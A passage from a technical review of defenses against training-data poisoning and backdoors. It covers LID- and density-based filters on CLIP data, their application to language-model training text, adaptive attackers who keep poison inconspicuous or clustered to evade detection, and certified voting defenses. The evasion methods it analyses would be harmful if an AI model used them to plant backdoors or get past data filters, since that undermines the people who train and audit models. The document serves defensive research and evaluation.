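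The published results on CLIP are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues conclude that detectors based on density ratios find the poisoned pairs easily, whereas existing methods for finding backdoor samples fail. In their experiments, poisoned samples had higher plain LID than clean ones at some poisoning rates and lower plain LID at others, so a defender who does not know the rate would not know whether to remove the samples with high or low values. Detection here depends mostly on sparsity, and LID is useful mainly as a correction to it.

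The benefit of the correction is less certain. DAO and SLOF would rank points in the same order if LID were the same everywhere and all of a point's neighbors were equally crowded, but they can disagree when LID varies. For example, a point with a distance ratio of 1.5 in a three-dimensional region has a DAO score of 3.4, while a point with a ratio of 1.3 in a twelve-dimensional region scores 23. DAO therefore ranks the second point as more suspicious, although SLOF ranks the first higher.

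DAO's densities are correct if the LID estimates are accurate, but the method is sensitive to errors in them. With 16 neighbors, an estimate of 12 has a standard error of 3. For the second point, an LID of 9 would give a score of 11, and an LID of 15 would give a score of 51. Averaging over neighbors only partly reduces this error because nearby points share many of the same neighbors.

Outside data poisoning, Anderberg and colleagues' tests on general outlier detection favored DAO over SLOF. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) compared SLOF, DAO and nearest-neighbor distance for keeping image–text models from relying on misleading associations, such as linking an object to its typical background. It chose SLOF because that task needs a direct measure of how far a sample lies from the core of its group.

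### When there is too much poison

All four scores fail in the case shown in the last row of the table. When a group of poisoned samples is so large that their nearest neighbors are also poisoned, SLOF and DAO fall to about 1, and the k-th-neighbor distance is smaller than for clean data. A density detector is therefore less effective against a large amount of poison than a small amount.

The critical rate depends on how many samples the detector searches. Suppose it looks for 16 neighbors within random batches of 2,000 pairs. The average number of poisoned pairs in a batch is then:

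| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs per batch |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 10% | 200 |

When 0.01 percent of the data is poisoned, a poisoned pair is usually the only one in its batch. At 1 percent, the batch contains enough other poisoned pairs to fill that pair's neighborhood, if they all have similar features. With k = 16 neighbors and batches of 2,000, this becomes possible at around 0.8 percent (16/2,000). A smaller batch or a larger k would raise that threshold, but smaller batches make clean data look sparser, and a larger k makes the neighborhood less local.

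Attackers can also cause clustering deliberately. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that draws poisoned samples into compact groups, and report success rates above 99.9 percent under nineteen defenses.

### Cleaning a web-scale data set

Huang and colleagues report that their detector can clean CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned images from the web, within 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. If the time grows in proportion to the number of image-caption pairs, cleaning 400 million pairs, the number OpenAI used to train the original CLIP, would take about 33 hours.

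The 15 minutes do not include training the CLIP model whose features the detector measures. The defender has to train a model on the poisoned data, score the pairs, remove the suspicious ones, and train again on what remains. For a large model, the two training runs would take far longer than the detection.

At such low poisoning rates, most of the pairs a filter removes will be clean. In a set of 3 million pairs with 300 poisoned ones, a filter that catches 99 percent of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones would remove 297 poisoned pairs and about 30,000 clean ones. A defender with this much data can spare the clean pairs. Missing poisoned pairs is the more serious error, since a backdoor may need only a few hundred of them.

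Huang and colleagues also applied their method to the original CC3M, without adding any poison. The images it flagged as suspicious included about 800 that resemble one another and share a caption about a birthday cake with candles in the form of a number. This repetition had accidentally created a backdoor, which a popular model released by the OpenCLIP project had learned.

A detector of sparse neighborhoods may be able to find hundreds of similar pictures partly because it looks for neighbors within small random batches, which earlier defenses used only to save time. The 800 images are less than 0.03 percent of CC3M, so a random batch of 2,000 pairs would contain one of them about half the time on average, and would seldom contain many. If the detector searched the whole collection instead, it would find each image in a dense group.

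The discovery shows that the filter can find a backdoor without prior information about it, and that a flagged sample need not come from an attacker. Web collections also contain rare and mass-produced images that the filter can flag, so a defender who wants to know whether someone has tampered with the data still has to inspect the flagged samples.

### Comparing images with captions

Density describes how typical a sample is, but an effective poisoned pair may be quite typical. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make this objection to density methods, among others, in *TraceGuard*. They argue that poisoned pairs must repeatedly push the model toward the same target to succeed, whatever the density around each pair, so their filter looks for traces of that shared effect.

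It still uses neighborhoods, but compares those of the image with those of the text. One of its six measurements, Neighbor Support, takes the k images closest to a given image and averages the similarity between its caption and theirs:

S(i) = (1/k) Σ ⟨e(y_i), e(y_j)⟩

where y_i is the caption of image i, e(y_i) its features, and the sum runs over the k neighboring images j. A dog with a caption about bananas has other dogs as neighbors, whose captions are about dogs, so its support is low. Other measurements look for phrases that recur across the collection, and for phrases whose removal makes a caption fit its neighbors better. TraceGuard ranks all pairs on each measurement and suspects those near the top of several rankings. It uses ready-made image and text networks, so the defender does not have to train a model on the poisoned data first.

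In 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean data. On CC3M, 5.4 percent would be about 160,000 clean pairs. When models were trained on the remaining data, the attack's measured effect was at most 1 percent in 13 of the settings. Li and colleagues also report that TraceGuard can miss poison from attackers who adapt to it and can remove clean data from collections that contain no poison.

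### Text for language models

Some of TraceGuard's tests used image–text data for fine-tuning models that generate text, which is the closest this line of work has come to language models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a filter that applies LID, SLOF or DAO to language models' training text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly depends on the size of the training set. About 250 were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned share therefore shrinks as developers collect more text. In a set of 100 million documents, a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of clean documents would discard about a million of them to catch 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned documents might well be isolated, as poisoned samples are in CLIP, but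 so are many legitimate texts in rare languages or on unusual subjects.

Researchers have tried related ideas on the smaller data sets used for fine-tuning. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses distances between samples, but it measures them within classes and does not estimate a local dimension. *GradSentry* (2026) uses gradients instead of neighborhoods.

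*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested whether outlier detectors, including some that use a model's internal features, could identify inputs containing a backdoor trigger in language models. Each detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With a simple trigger, the detectors that used internal features scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. With a trigger that depended on context, two of these detectors were close to chance. All of these tests used models that had already been trained. Finding poisoned documents before training could be harder, because no model has yet learned to treat the trigger differently from other text.

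## Attackers who know the defense

Most of the attackers in these studies did not know about the defense. An adaptive attacker does, and can choose poison that gets a harmless-looking score. BIG-LID is the only method in this table known to have faced one:

| Method | Errors or attacks in the published tests | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| D2L | Random label noise | None known |
| K-LID-SVM | Five label-flip attacks and three feature-poisoning attacks; another flip attack by Bal and colleagues | None; Weerasinghe and colleagues left it to further study |
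| N-LID | Gradient attack on linear regression | None known |
| BIG-LID | Gradient attack on nonlinear regression | Tested by Weerasinghe and colleagues; error rose by less than 1 percent |
| FedCorr | Random label noise; inverted labels, by Augello and colleagues | None known |
| CoLafier | Random, systematic and human labeling errors | None known |
| COLLIDER | Backdoor attacks with several kinds of trigger | None in the main text |
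| SLOF and DAO on CLIP | Ten backdoor and targeted attacks | None in the main text |

The K-LID-SVM paper ends by proposing a study that would build K-LID into the attack and measure how much harm the attacker gives up to stay hidden. Weerasinghe et al. also argue there that secrecy is a poor basis for security, so they assume the attacker knows the SVM's settings, but they don't extend this assumption to the defense. Dolatabadi et al. and Huang et al. took their attacks from earlier work, so those attacks could not have been designed to evade the new filters.

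### BIG-LID's own test

BIG-LID looks for high LID among the training points that most influence the model's error. Weerasinghe and colleagues therefore gave their adaptive attacker a reason to keep LID low. The ordinary attacker moves the poisoned points to maximize E, the model's error on validation data. The adaptive one maximizes

E − a · Σ LID(x_i)

where the sum runs over the poisoned points and a sets the price of a high LID.

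With 10 percent of the data poisoned, this attack raised the error by less than 1 percent on all three data sets. The attack without the penalty had raised it by 7 percent on Appliances, 24 percent on House and 29 percent on Heart Disease. Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that BIG-LID makes adaptive attacks impractical.

They attribute the failure to how LID depends on a point's nearest neighbors. At each step, the attacker computes which direction would lower the point's LID, given its current neighbors. But the neighbors change as the point moves, so that direction may not lead to a low LID.

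Suppose a poisoned point is at 0 on a line, other points are at −4, 3 and 4.2, and the estimate uses two neighbors. The two nearest are at distances 3 and 4, so the estimated LID is 7.0. According to the gradient, moving right, toward the nearer neighbor, lowers the estimate. If the neighbors stayed the same, a move of 0.5 would change the distances to 2.5 and 4.5 and cut the estimate to 3.4. But after the move, the point at 4.2 is only 3.7 away and replaces the one at −4, so the estimate falls only to 5.1. In the real attack, the other poisoned points also move, which makes the effect of a step even harder to predict.

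This explains why the attacker's search went wrong, but positions with low LID still exist. When one neighbor replaces another, both are equally far away, so the LID estimate changes slope but does not jump. A method that follows the local slope can miss the low-LID positions. Low-LID poison is possible, since one close companion can be enough to produce it, but it is not yet known whether such poison can also do much harm.

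### What the 1 percent figure leaves open

The result depends heavily on a, but the paper gives neits value nor results for other values. Suppose a clean model has a mean squared error of 0.01. Raising that by 24 percent adds 0.0024 to the attacker's objective. With 100 poisoned points, lowering each one's LID by 1 adds 100a, which is the same amount when a is 0.000024. If a were 0.01, lowering the LID would add more than 400 times as much to the objective as the damage does. The attacker would then practically ignore the model's error, and the poison would be harmless whether or not the defense works.

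It is also unclear whether the figure of less than 1 percent comes from a defended or an undefended model. The increases of 7, 24 and 29 percent match those reported for ridge regression with no defense. If the smaller figure also comes from an undefended model, the penalized attack was nearly harmless even without BIG-LID, so the test does not show whether BIG-LID would have caught the poison.

If the 1 percent figure for House comes from a model protected by BIG-LID, it should be compared with the ordinary attack's effect on the same protected model. That attack raised the error by less than 5 percent on House and Appliances when 6 percent of the data was poisoned. Much of the apparent drop from 24 percent to 1 percent on House could then be due to BIG-LID's usual effect rather than the attacker's difficulty in adapting.

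Comparing the damage from the adaptive and ordinary attacks is a simple check for this second case. An attacker who knows the defense can always set *a* to zero and run the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack on a protected model must do at least as much damage as the ordinary one. If the ordinary attack raised a protected model's error by 3 percent and the adaptive attack raised it by 1 percent, the adaptive attacker failed to find the best attack.

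Weerasinghe and colleagues do not report the LID of the poison that the penalized attack produced, or how much of it BIG-LID flagged, so two explanations remain possible. The attacker may have reached a low LID but made the poison harmless in doing so, which would be good news for the defender. Or the misleading gradients may have made the attack fail altogether, in which case a better search might succeed.

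The attacker also adapted to only one part of the defense and did not try to keep BIG-LID from selecting the poisoned points as influential.

### The same failure in an earlier detector

Weerasinghe and colleagues write that their result supports earlier findings, including those in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). That paper attributes the failure of a similar attack to the same cause but draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

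Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters at test time. They found that seven looked strong because they deprived the attacker of useful gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The seven included the LID detector from early 2018 that had inspired the work on poisoning. Its developers had told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense, although the LID paper argued that the detector was hard to evade.

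The developers had based that argument on an attack with an LID penalty, much like the later attack on BIG-LID. They searched for the best penalty weight, and the attack still almost always failed. Varying a alone would therefore not have made BIG-LID's test convincing.

Athalye and colleagues took the failure as a sign that something was wrong with the attack. The attack could alter an image without limit, which should always be enough to fool a classifier, so a success rate below 100% meant that the search had got stuck. They traced the problem to the changing neighbors.

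Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector instead of trying to repair the search. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples, which the network assigns to the wrong class by a wide margin, changing each pixel by at most 1.5 percent of its range. The network's accuracy fell to 2 percent, and the detector passed 97 percent of the altered images as normal, compared with 98 percent of unaltered images. They asked whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or only a by-product of certain attacks.

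### Would better training data fix the detector?

The detector had learned from low-confidence examples, so training it on high-confidence ones might have improved it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested this with two attacks in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the overall size of the change small. The elastic-net attack, EAD, also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. Both let the attacker set how confident the network should be in the wrong answer.

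Lu and colleagues trained one set of detectors on exactly the attack and confidence setting that they would face. They trained another set on the same attack with five confidence settings mixed together. The table gives the percentage of altered CIFAR-10 images that each detector caught:

| Attack | Confidence setting | Trained on the same setting | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 89.2 | 44.6 |
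| | 20 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| | 40 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| EAD | 0 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| | 20 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| | 40 | 41.3 | 43.1 |

Even with perfect information about the attack, the detector missed more than half of the images in five of these six cases. Training on the mixture halved the detector's success in the one case where it had done well. This surprised Lu and colleagues because the mixture contained five times as many examples.

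On CIFAR-10, the LID detectors trained on the mixture still gave a higher score to an altered image than to a normal one in 81 to 84 percent of pairs. This is well above chance, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot.

Lu and colleagues also made altered images on one network and used them against another. The detector caught only 31 percent of the high-confidence EAD images on MNIST, although about 98 percent of them fooled the target network. It caught only 1 percent of the lowest-confidence Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10, but that result is weaker evidence against the detector because the target network still classified 96 percent of those images correctly.

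### What carries over to training data

These detection rates do not transfer directly to poisoning. The detector had clean neighbors for comparison and labeled examples of attacks, and BIG-LID has neither. The attacks also differ, because an altered test input has to fool a trained model, while poison has to affect a model the defender has yet to train. Regression also has no obvious equivalent of a high-confidence wrong answer.

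The explanation for the failed search applies to both tests, because both added the same LID estimate to the attacker's objective and had the same problem with changing neighbors. That problem may be less of an obstacle for an attacker who poisons labels. K-LID-SVM's attacker chooses from a finite list of possible flips and can work out how suspicious each one would look without a gradient of LID. BIG-LID's test is therefore not evidence that K-LID-SVM would resist an attacker who knows the defense.

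An attack can also evade an LID defense without being designed to. Huang and colleagues used plain LID to look for poison in CLIP's training data, with two types of image network and ten attacks, none aimed at LID. The chance that a poisoned sample scored higher than a clean one ranged from 99 percent down to 13 percent, far worse than guessing. BIG-LID has been tested against only one ordinary attack, so its results may depend on the kind of poison that attack produces.

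The mixture experiment suggests a risk for K-LID-SVM in particular. A defender who simulates attacks to learn what suspicious values look like, but doesn't know which attack to expect, might pool the results of several. Lu and colleagues did roughly that, and it made their detector worse.

Someone who poisons training data can also change a point's neighbors, which a test-time attacker cannot do. Weerasinghe and colleagues mention related work by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang on filters that remove outliers before training. The filter in that work performed well when the defender had built it from clean data, but when the poison had also affected the filter, the attacker could subvert it and do more harm. Poison can usually affect defenses based on LID too, because they take each point's neighbors from the data under suspicion.

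In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later broke several defenses of this type with attacks that took the filters into account. Those defenses measured abnormality in other ways, so LID could in principle do better. But their work shows why a filter's success against attackers who ignore it is weak evidence that it will stop attackers who plan for it.

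### Does hiding cost the attacker too much?

Poison that looks normal may do little harm. An attacker who moves a point only slightly keeps its LID close to normal but usually also changes the model less. If the attacker must give up most of the damage to evade the filter, the defense has succeeded without detecting the poison.

Whether an attacker gains by hiding poisoned points depends on how much of their effect hiding preserves and how the defender treats suspicious points. K-LID-SVM gives the most suspicious points a weight of 0.1. Suppose a well-hidden point gets a weight of 0.9, and harm is roughly proportional to weight. The hidden point then does more harm than the conspicuous one if hiding preserves more than a ninth of its effect. Against a filter that reliably deletes conspicuous poison, the attacker gains if hiding preserves any effect at all.

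BIG-LID's test supports the defenders' reply if the attacker searched well and the figure of less than 1 percent is for an undefended model, but neither condition is certain. If both hold, keeping LID low reduced the damage from the attack by at least 86 percent on Appliances and about 96 percent on the other two data sets.

The nearest attack on SVMs provides another test, because a wrong label is less conspicuous close to the boundary, where both classes are nearby. The farfirst attack's flips, far from the boundary, should stand out most. The table gives the test errors, in percent, averaged over flip rates from 0 to 30 percent:

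| Data set | Random, no defense | Nearest, no defense | Nearest, K-LID-SVM | Farfirst, no defense | Farfirst, K-LID-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.64 | 6.73 | 1.56 | 12.93 | 3.08 |
| Acoustic | 27.80 | 26.76 | 25.94 | 39.22 | 35.01 |
| Ijcnn1 | 16.79 | 13.90 | 12.38 | 34.42 | 29.91 |
| Seismic | 25.45 | 20.68 | 19.82 | 33.16 | 31.20 |
| Splice | 24.77 | 22.79 | 21.30 | 31.60 | 28.29 |
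| OMNeT | 29.19 | 30.64 | 26.42 | 36.75 | 32.10 |

Weerasinghe and colleagues write that the nearest attack did the least harm in every test, and they suspect that flips close to the boundary move it less. The table only partly supports that ranking, because random flips did less harm than nearest flips on both OMNeT and MNIST when there was no defense. On MNIST, the error under nearest flips was ten times as high as under random flips.

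Nearest flips did much less harm than farfirst flips on every data set, so staying near the boundary weakens the attack. Farfirst flips did more harm even when K-LID-SVM was in use, so an attacker choosing between the two would do better to ignore the defense. This supports the defenders' reply, but awkwardly, because an attacker doesn't need to hide when the defense lets so much of the conspicuous attack through.

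The nearest attack also doesn't represent an adaptive attacker well. It selects flips by their distance from the boundary, ignoring how suspicious they look and how much harm they do. On MNIST the flips were not well hidden, since K-LID-SVM removed most of the extra error. An adaptive attacker would choose the most harmful flips that look normal, and many of these may lie farther from the boundary. The harm from nearest flips is therefore closer to the minimum that hidden attacks could do than to the maximum.

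For backdoors the reply is weaker. A backdoor needs only a few hundred samples in a set of millions, so an attacker can afford to lose many of them to the filter. Nor were the best-hidden attacks on CLIP consistently the least effective. Huang and colleagues report these results for one type of image network, ViT-B/16, where detection is the chance that DAO scores a poisoned sample above a clean one:

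| Attack | Attack success rate | Detection by DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the image | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Blended picture | 95.8% | 84.5% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 19.0% | 70.8% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 12.2% | 95.6% |

The attack that left the captions unchanged fits the defenders' argument, since it was the hardest to detect and seldom worked. The blended picture doesn't fit, because it was the second hardest of the ten attacks to detect and worked nearly every time. Warping was easy to detect even though it seldom worked. With the other type of network, ResNet-50, DAO's figure was at least 97 percent for every attack. Huang and colleagues point out that the defender controls training and can filter the data with ResNet-50, then train a different network on the cleaned data.

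An attacker might instead try to hide poisoned samples by adding enough of them that they become one another's neighbors. Huang and colleagues increased the poisoned share of a batch from 0.1 to 12.5 percent and found that the distance from a poisoned sample to its 16th-nearest neighbor fell sharply. But they also report that their density-based detectors consistently identified poison at poisoning rates of up to 10 percent. This is better than a simple count of likely neighbors would suggest, so adding more poison may not be enough by itself to defeat the filter. They did not test larger amounts of poison that was also designed to look normal.

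### What a convincing test would report

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack is therefore informative only if the researchers tried hard to make it succeed.

They list several signs that a search has got stuck, most of which have counterparts in poisoning:

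- The adaptive attack does less damage than the ordinary attack on the same protected model.
- Damage does not increase when the attacker may add more poison or move it farther.
- Randomly chosen poison does as much harm as poison from the gradient search.

BIG-LID reports its adaptive test at only one poisoning rate and one limit on the size of the moves, so readers cannot check the second of these signs. A fuller test would vary both, along with the penalty weight and the starting points.

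A test should also report the damage from the ordinary and the adaptive attack, each on a protected and an unprotected model. Comparing the two attacks on the unprotected model shows how much damage the attacker gives up by designing the poison to evade the defense, while the same comparison on the protected model shows how much the attacker gains. The share of poison that the defense flagged would show whether the adaptive attack evaded the defense or merely became harmless.

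When researchers test a defense against several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack for each input before averaging. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half of the test images, but on different halves. The average success rate is 50 percent, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds every time. The equivalent in poisoning is to report the worst result for each data set and poisoning rate. K-LID-SVM's tables average over all flip rates, including those with little or no poison, which makes the worst results hard to see.

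Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. The K-LID-SVM experiments used small training sets because the optimized attacks were slow. A real attacker might be willing to wait, so the results are weak evidence of how the defense would handle strong attacks on larger data sets.

Finally, other researchers can attack a defense properly only if they know all its settings. Weerasinghe and colleagues leave several of BIG-LID's settings out of the paper, but they have released the code for both BIG-LID and K-LID-SVM, which should make these tests easier to run.

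## How local dimension compares with simpler and with certified defenses

LID takes some effort to estimate, and a high or low value does not prove that a point is poisoned. A defender could instead use simpler methods that count a point's neighbors or compare their labels, or a certified defense, which guarantees that a limited amount of poisoned data cannot change a given prediction.

### Relabeling by majority vote

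In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) give each training point the most common label among its k nearest neighbors if that label's share of the neighbors reaches a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1. They expected the most damaging flips to be far from the decision boundary, where most neighbors share a label.

The flipped point in the K-LID-SVM example has neighbors from its true class at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and from the other class at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. Three of its four nearest neighbors overall have the true label, so relabeling the point from those four restores it at any agreement threshold up to 0.75. K-LID-SVM uses two dimension estimates, a kernel and a fitted curve to reduce the same point's weight to 0.10.

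Unlike plain LID, the vote also accounts for which class is closer. If the other class's neighbors were at distances 10, 20, 30 and 40, both LID estimates would be 1.7 and their ratio would be an unremarkable 1, but the vote for the true label would be unanimous. A distant class would rarely be so spread out, but the example shows that LID can miss an obvious flip.

Paudice and colleagues tested relabeling on three data sets, against an attack that repeatedly flips whichever label most increases the error. Flipping 20 percent of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on spam. Relabeling brought the error back to about its clean level on the cancer and spam data, and close to it on MNIST. Without an attack, relabeling raised the error slightly.

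However, each training set had only 100 points, and the defender chose k using another 100 points that the attacker could not alter. A defender with that much trusted data could train on it instead. The experiment shows that the vote can work, but not that it would work with a much smaller trusted set.

The K-LID-SVM paper did not compare its method with relabeling. Bal and colleagues tested both methods in 2025, but not on equal terms. It is therefore unclear whether local dimension adds anything useful to a vote on labels.

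### Voting in a network's features

A vote among nearest neighbors can also detect poison that has the correct label. The defense in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) measures distances in the second-to-last layer of a trained network and deletes any point whose label is not the most common among its k nearest neighbors.

A feature collision attack might alter frog pictures so that the network represents them close to a target airplane. Most of their neighbors are then airplanes, which outvote the label "frog". The poisoned frogs also count as neighbors of one another and share that label, so k, the number of neighbors that vote, should be more than twice the number of poisoned frogs. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k at one to two times the number of images in a class, which doesn't require knowing how many are poisoned.

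Against feature collisions on CIFAR-10, the voting defense removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6 percent of the clean ones. Deleting the images farthest from their class average removed only 395 of the poisoned images. In a second test, where the attacker surrounded the target with poisoned images, the voting defense removed all 510 of them and 4.3 percent of the clean images. Each training set in that test had about 500 images, five of them poisoned, so the defense deleted roughly 21 clean images per set.

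These results depend on good features, which came from networks trained on clean data. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger attack, found that the defense caught all the poisoned images once k was about twice their number, but missed most of them when they outnumbered the clean images in the target's class.

LID has the same problem when poison fills a neighborhood, but it can fail with far fewer poisoned points. With two classes present, poisoned points must make up about half of the k neighbors to win a vote, whereas a single close neighbor can be enough to distort an LID estimate. Peri and colleagues did not compare their defense with an LID method.

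### Density, and the limit set by dimension

DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, counts the points within a fixed radius r of each point. Points with enough neighbors form the cores of clusters, points within r of a core join its cluster, and the rest are outliers. In *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) run DBSCAN on each class and keep only the largest cluster. They adjust r until that cluster has the expected number of clean points, so, like TRIM, the method requires knowing how many points are poisoned.

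Ideally, a defender would try every way of deleting the suspected number of points and choose the one that leaves the widest margin between the classes. With 50 poisoned points among 500, there are about 10⁶⁹ possibilities. Ding and colleagues proved that even a simplified, one-class version of this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Nor can an efficient algorithm guarantee an answer arbitrarily close to the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Heuristics may still work well in practice, and the proof helps explain why defenders rely on them.

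Ding and colleagues also asked how much clean data DBSCAN needs to remove all the poison. Suppose the clean data span a region of width Δ, and every poisoned point is at least δ away from it. If the edge of the region is smooth enough, the required number of clean points grows at least in proportion to

(Δ/δ)^ρ

where ρ is the doubling dimension, defined as the smallest number for which 2^ρ balls of radius r can always cover the data inside a ball of radius 2r. Like LID, it describes how fast data spread out with distance, but it gives one value for the whole set.

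If Δ is ten times δ, the factor is 100 in two dimensions, 100,000 in five and ten billion in ten. The full bound also includes a term that grows with the square of this factor. The bound does not depend on the number of recorded features, so data with thousands of features may still be manageable if its intrinsic dimension is low. In high-dimensional data, clean points can be so sparse that DBSCAN cannot distinguish them from poisoned points.

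The bound is probably pessimistic because it requires perfect removal, but experiments on synthetic data showed the same pattern. Ding and colleagues generated points from random polynomials and used the polynomial's degree as a rough stand-in for intrinsic dimension. As the degree rose from 25 to 65, the accuracy of most defenses fell sharply, while adding features had less effect. DBSCAN also did better than the other defenses on three real data sets with 4 to 10 percent poison.

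None of the competitors in the main comparison used LID. The closest direct comparison is in the K-LID-SVM paper, which tested Curie, an earlier defense that Ding and colleagues say uses DBSCAN. In its developers' own tests, K-LID-SVM's average error against poisoned features was only about one percentage point lower than Curie's. On CLIP, however, the density ratios SLOF and DAO did better than plain LID.

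### A guarantee against label flips

A certified defense gives each prediction a number, called a certificate. No attack that changed up to that many training points or labels could have changed the prediction, even if it was designed with the defense in mind.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, build such a defense by adding label noise of their own. In principle, they train on many copies of the data, flip each label in each copy with probability q, and let the resulting models vote. If p is the winning class's share of the vote in a two-class problem, the prediction stays the same for any number of malicious flips r that satisfies

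r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q)·log(q/(1 − q))]

With p at 99.9 percent, the prediction is safe against one flip when q is 0.1 and against 34 when q is 0.4. More noise hides the attacker's flips better, but it also makes such one-sided votes less likely. A tighter calculation roughly doubles the number of flips covered.

Training all those models would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear model whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a lower limit on p directly, with extra computation that grows only in proportion to the number of training points. However, the model needs features learned without the suspect labels, for example from the images alone.

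One test of the certified method used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. For more than 99 percent of test images, an attacker could change an undefended network's prediction by flipping at most 23 labels, choosing different labels for each image. The certified classifier was correct, and guaranteed to stay correct against 23 flips, on 81.3 percent of the test images. On CIFAR-10, it could guarantee a correct answer for half of the test images against up to 175 flips among 50,000 labels. The protection reduced clean accuracy on the digits 1 and 7 from 99.1 to 94.5 percent.

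### Voting over separate partitions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) extends the guarantee to added and deleted training points. The method divides the training set into k partitions, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A formula assigns each training point to a partition using only that point's content, so adding or deleting a point affects one partition and can change only one vote.

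Suppose 28 of 50 models vote "cat", 17 vote "dog" and five choose other classes. If an attacker adds five poisoned images, each in a different partition, and turns five "cat" votes into "dog" votes, cat still wins by 23 to 22, but a sixth image could reverse the result. The certificate is half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. The lead here is 11, so the certificate is 5. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so this prediction is safe against only two altered images.

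If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can train each model on all the images but only its own partition's labels. Levine and Feizi also assign images to partitions without using the labels, so each flipped label affects only one model.

The table shows how many changes their certificates cover for at least half of the test images. Training times are for a single GPU and equal the time per model multiplied by the number of models. For label flips, they exclude the time spent learning features from the images.

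| Data set | Protects against | Models | Changes covered | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Any poison | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | Any poison | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 13.5 hours |
| MNIST | Label flips | 3,000 | 645 | 93.90% | 8.0 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Any poison | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Any poison | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 2.4 hours |
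| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 0.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% | 5.5 hours |

The guarantee against label flips lowers accuracy only slightly, even on CIFAR-10, because all the models share features learned from the full set of images. Protection against arbitrary poison is much weaker on that dataset. It covers nine poisoned images, less than 0.02 percent of the training set, and accuracy is only 70 percent. Using 250 models lowers both the number of poisoned images covered and the accuracy, because each model has about 200 training images and is right just 35 percent of the time. The defender also has to run every model for each prediction.

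COLLIDER kept accuracy above 80 percent with about 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but nothing guarantees that it would stop a different attack.

For label flips in a two-class problem, the certified result is much stronger. On the digits 1 and 7, a special version of Levine and Feizi's method was correct on 95.5 percent of test images, with a guarantee against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels (46 percent). K-LID-SVM already weakened when 30 percent of labels were flipped, though its training sets were much smaller.

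*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the certified protection by using each training point to train several models. Further gains may depend on how well models learn from small samples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

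A defender could use LID to remove suspicious points before the vote. Filtering the whole training set before partitioning it would break the guarantee, because one poisoned point can change its neighbors' LID estimates and so cause deletions in many partitions. Filtering each partition separately would preserve the guarantee, as long as the filter always gives the same result for the same data. But with 1,200 partitions of MNIST, each partition has only about 50 images, so a point's 20 nearest neighbors would make up two-fifths of its partition.

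### Gradients and loss curves

Two backdoor detectors presented at conferences in 2025 look for poisoned data without measuring local dimension. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that a backdoored network gives poisoned and clean images in the target class similar internal activations. This makes distances between activations less useful, so the method compares gradients with respect to those activations instead.

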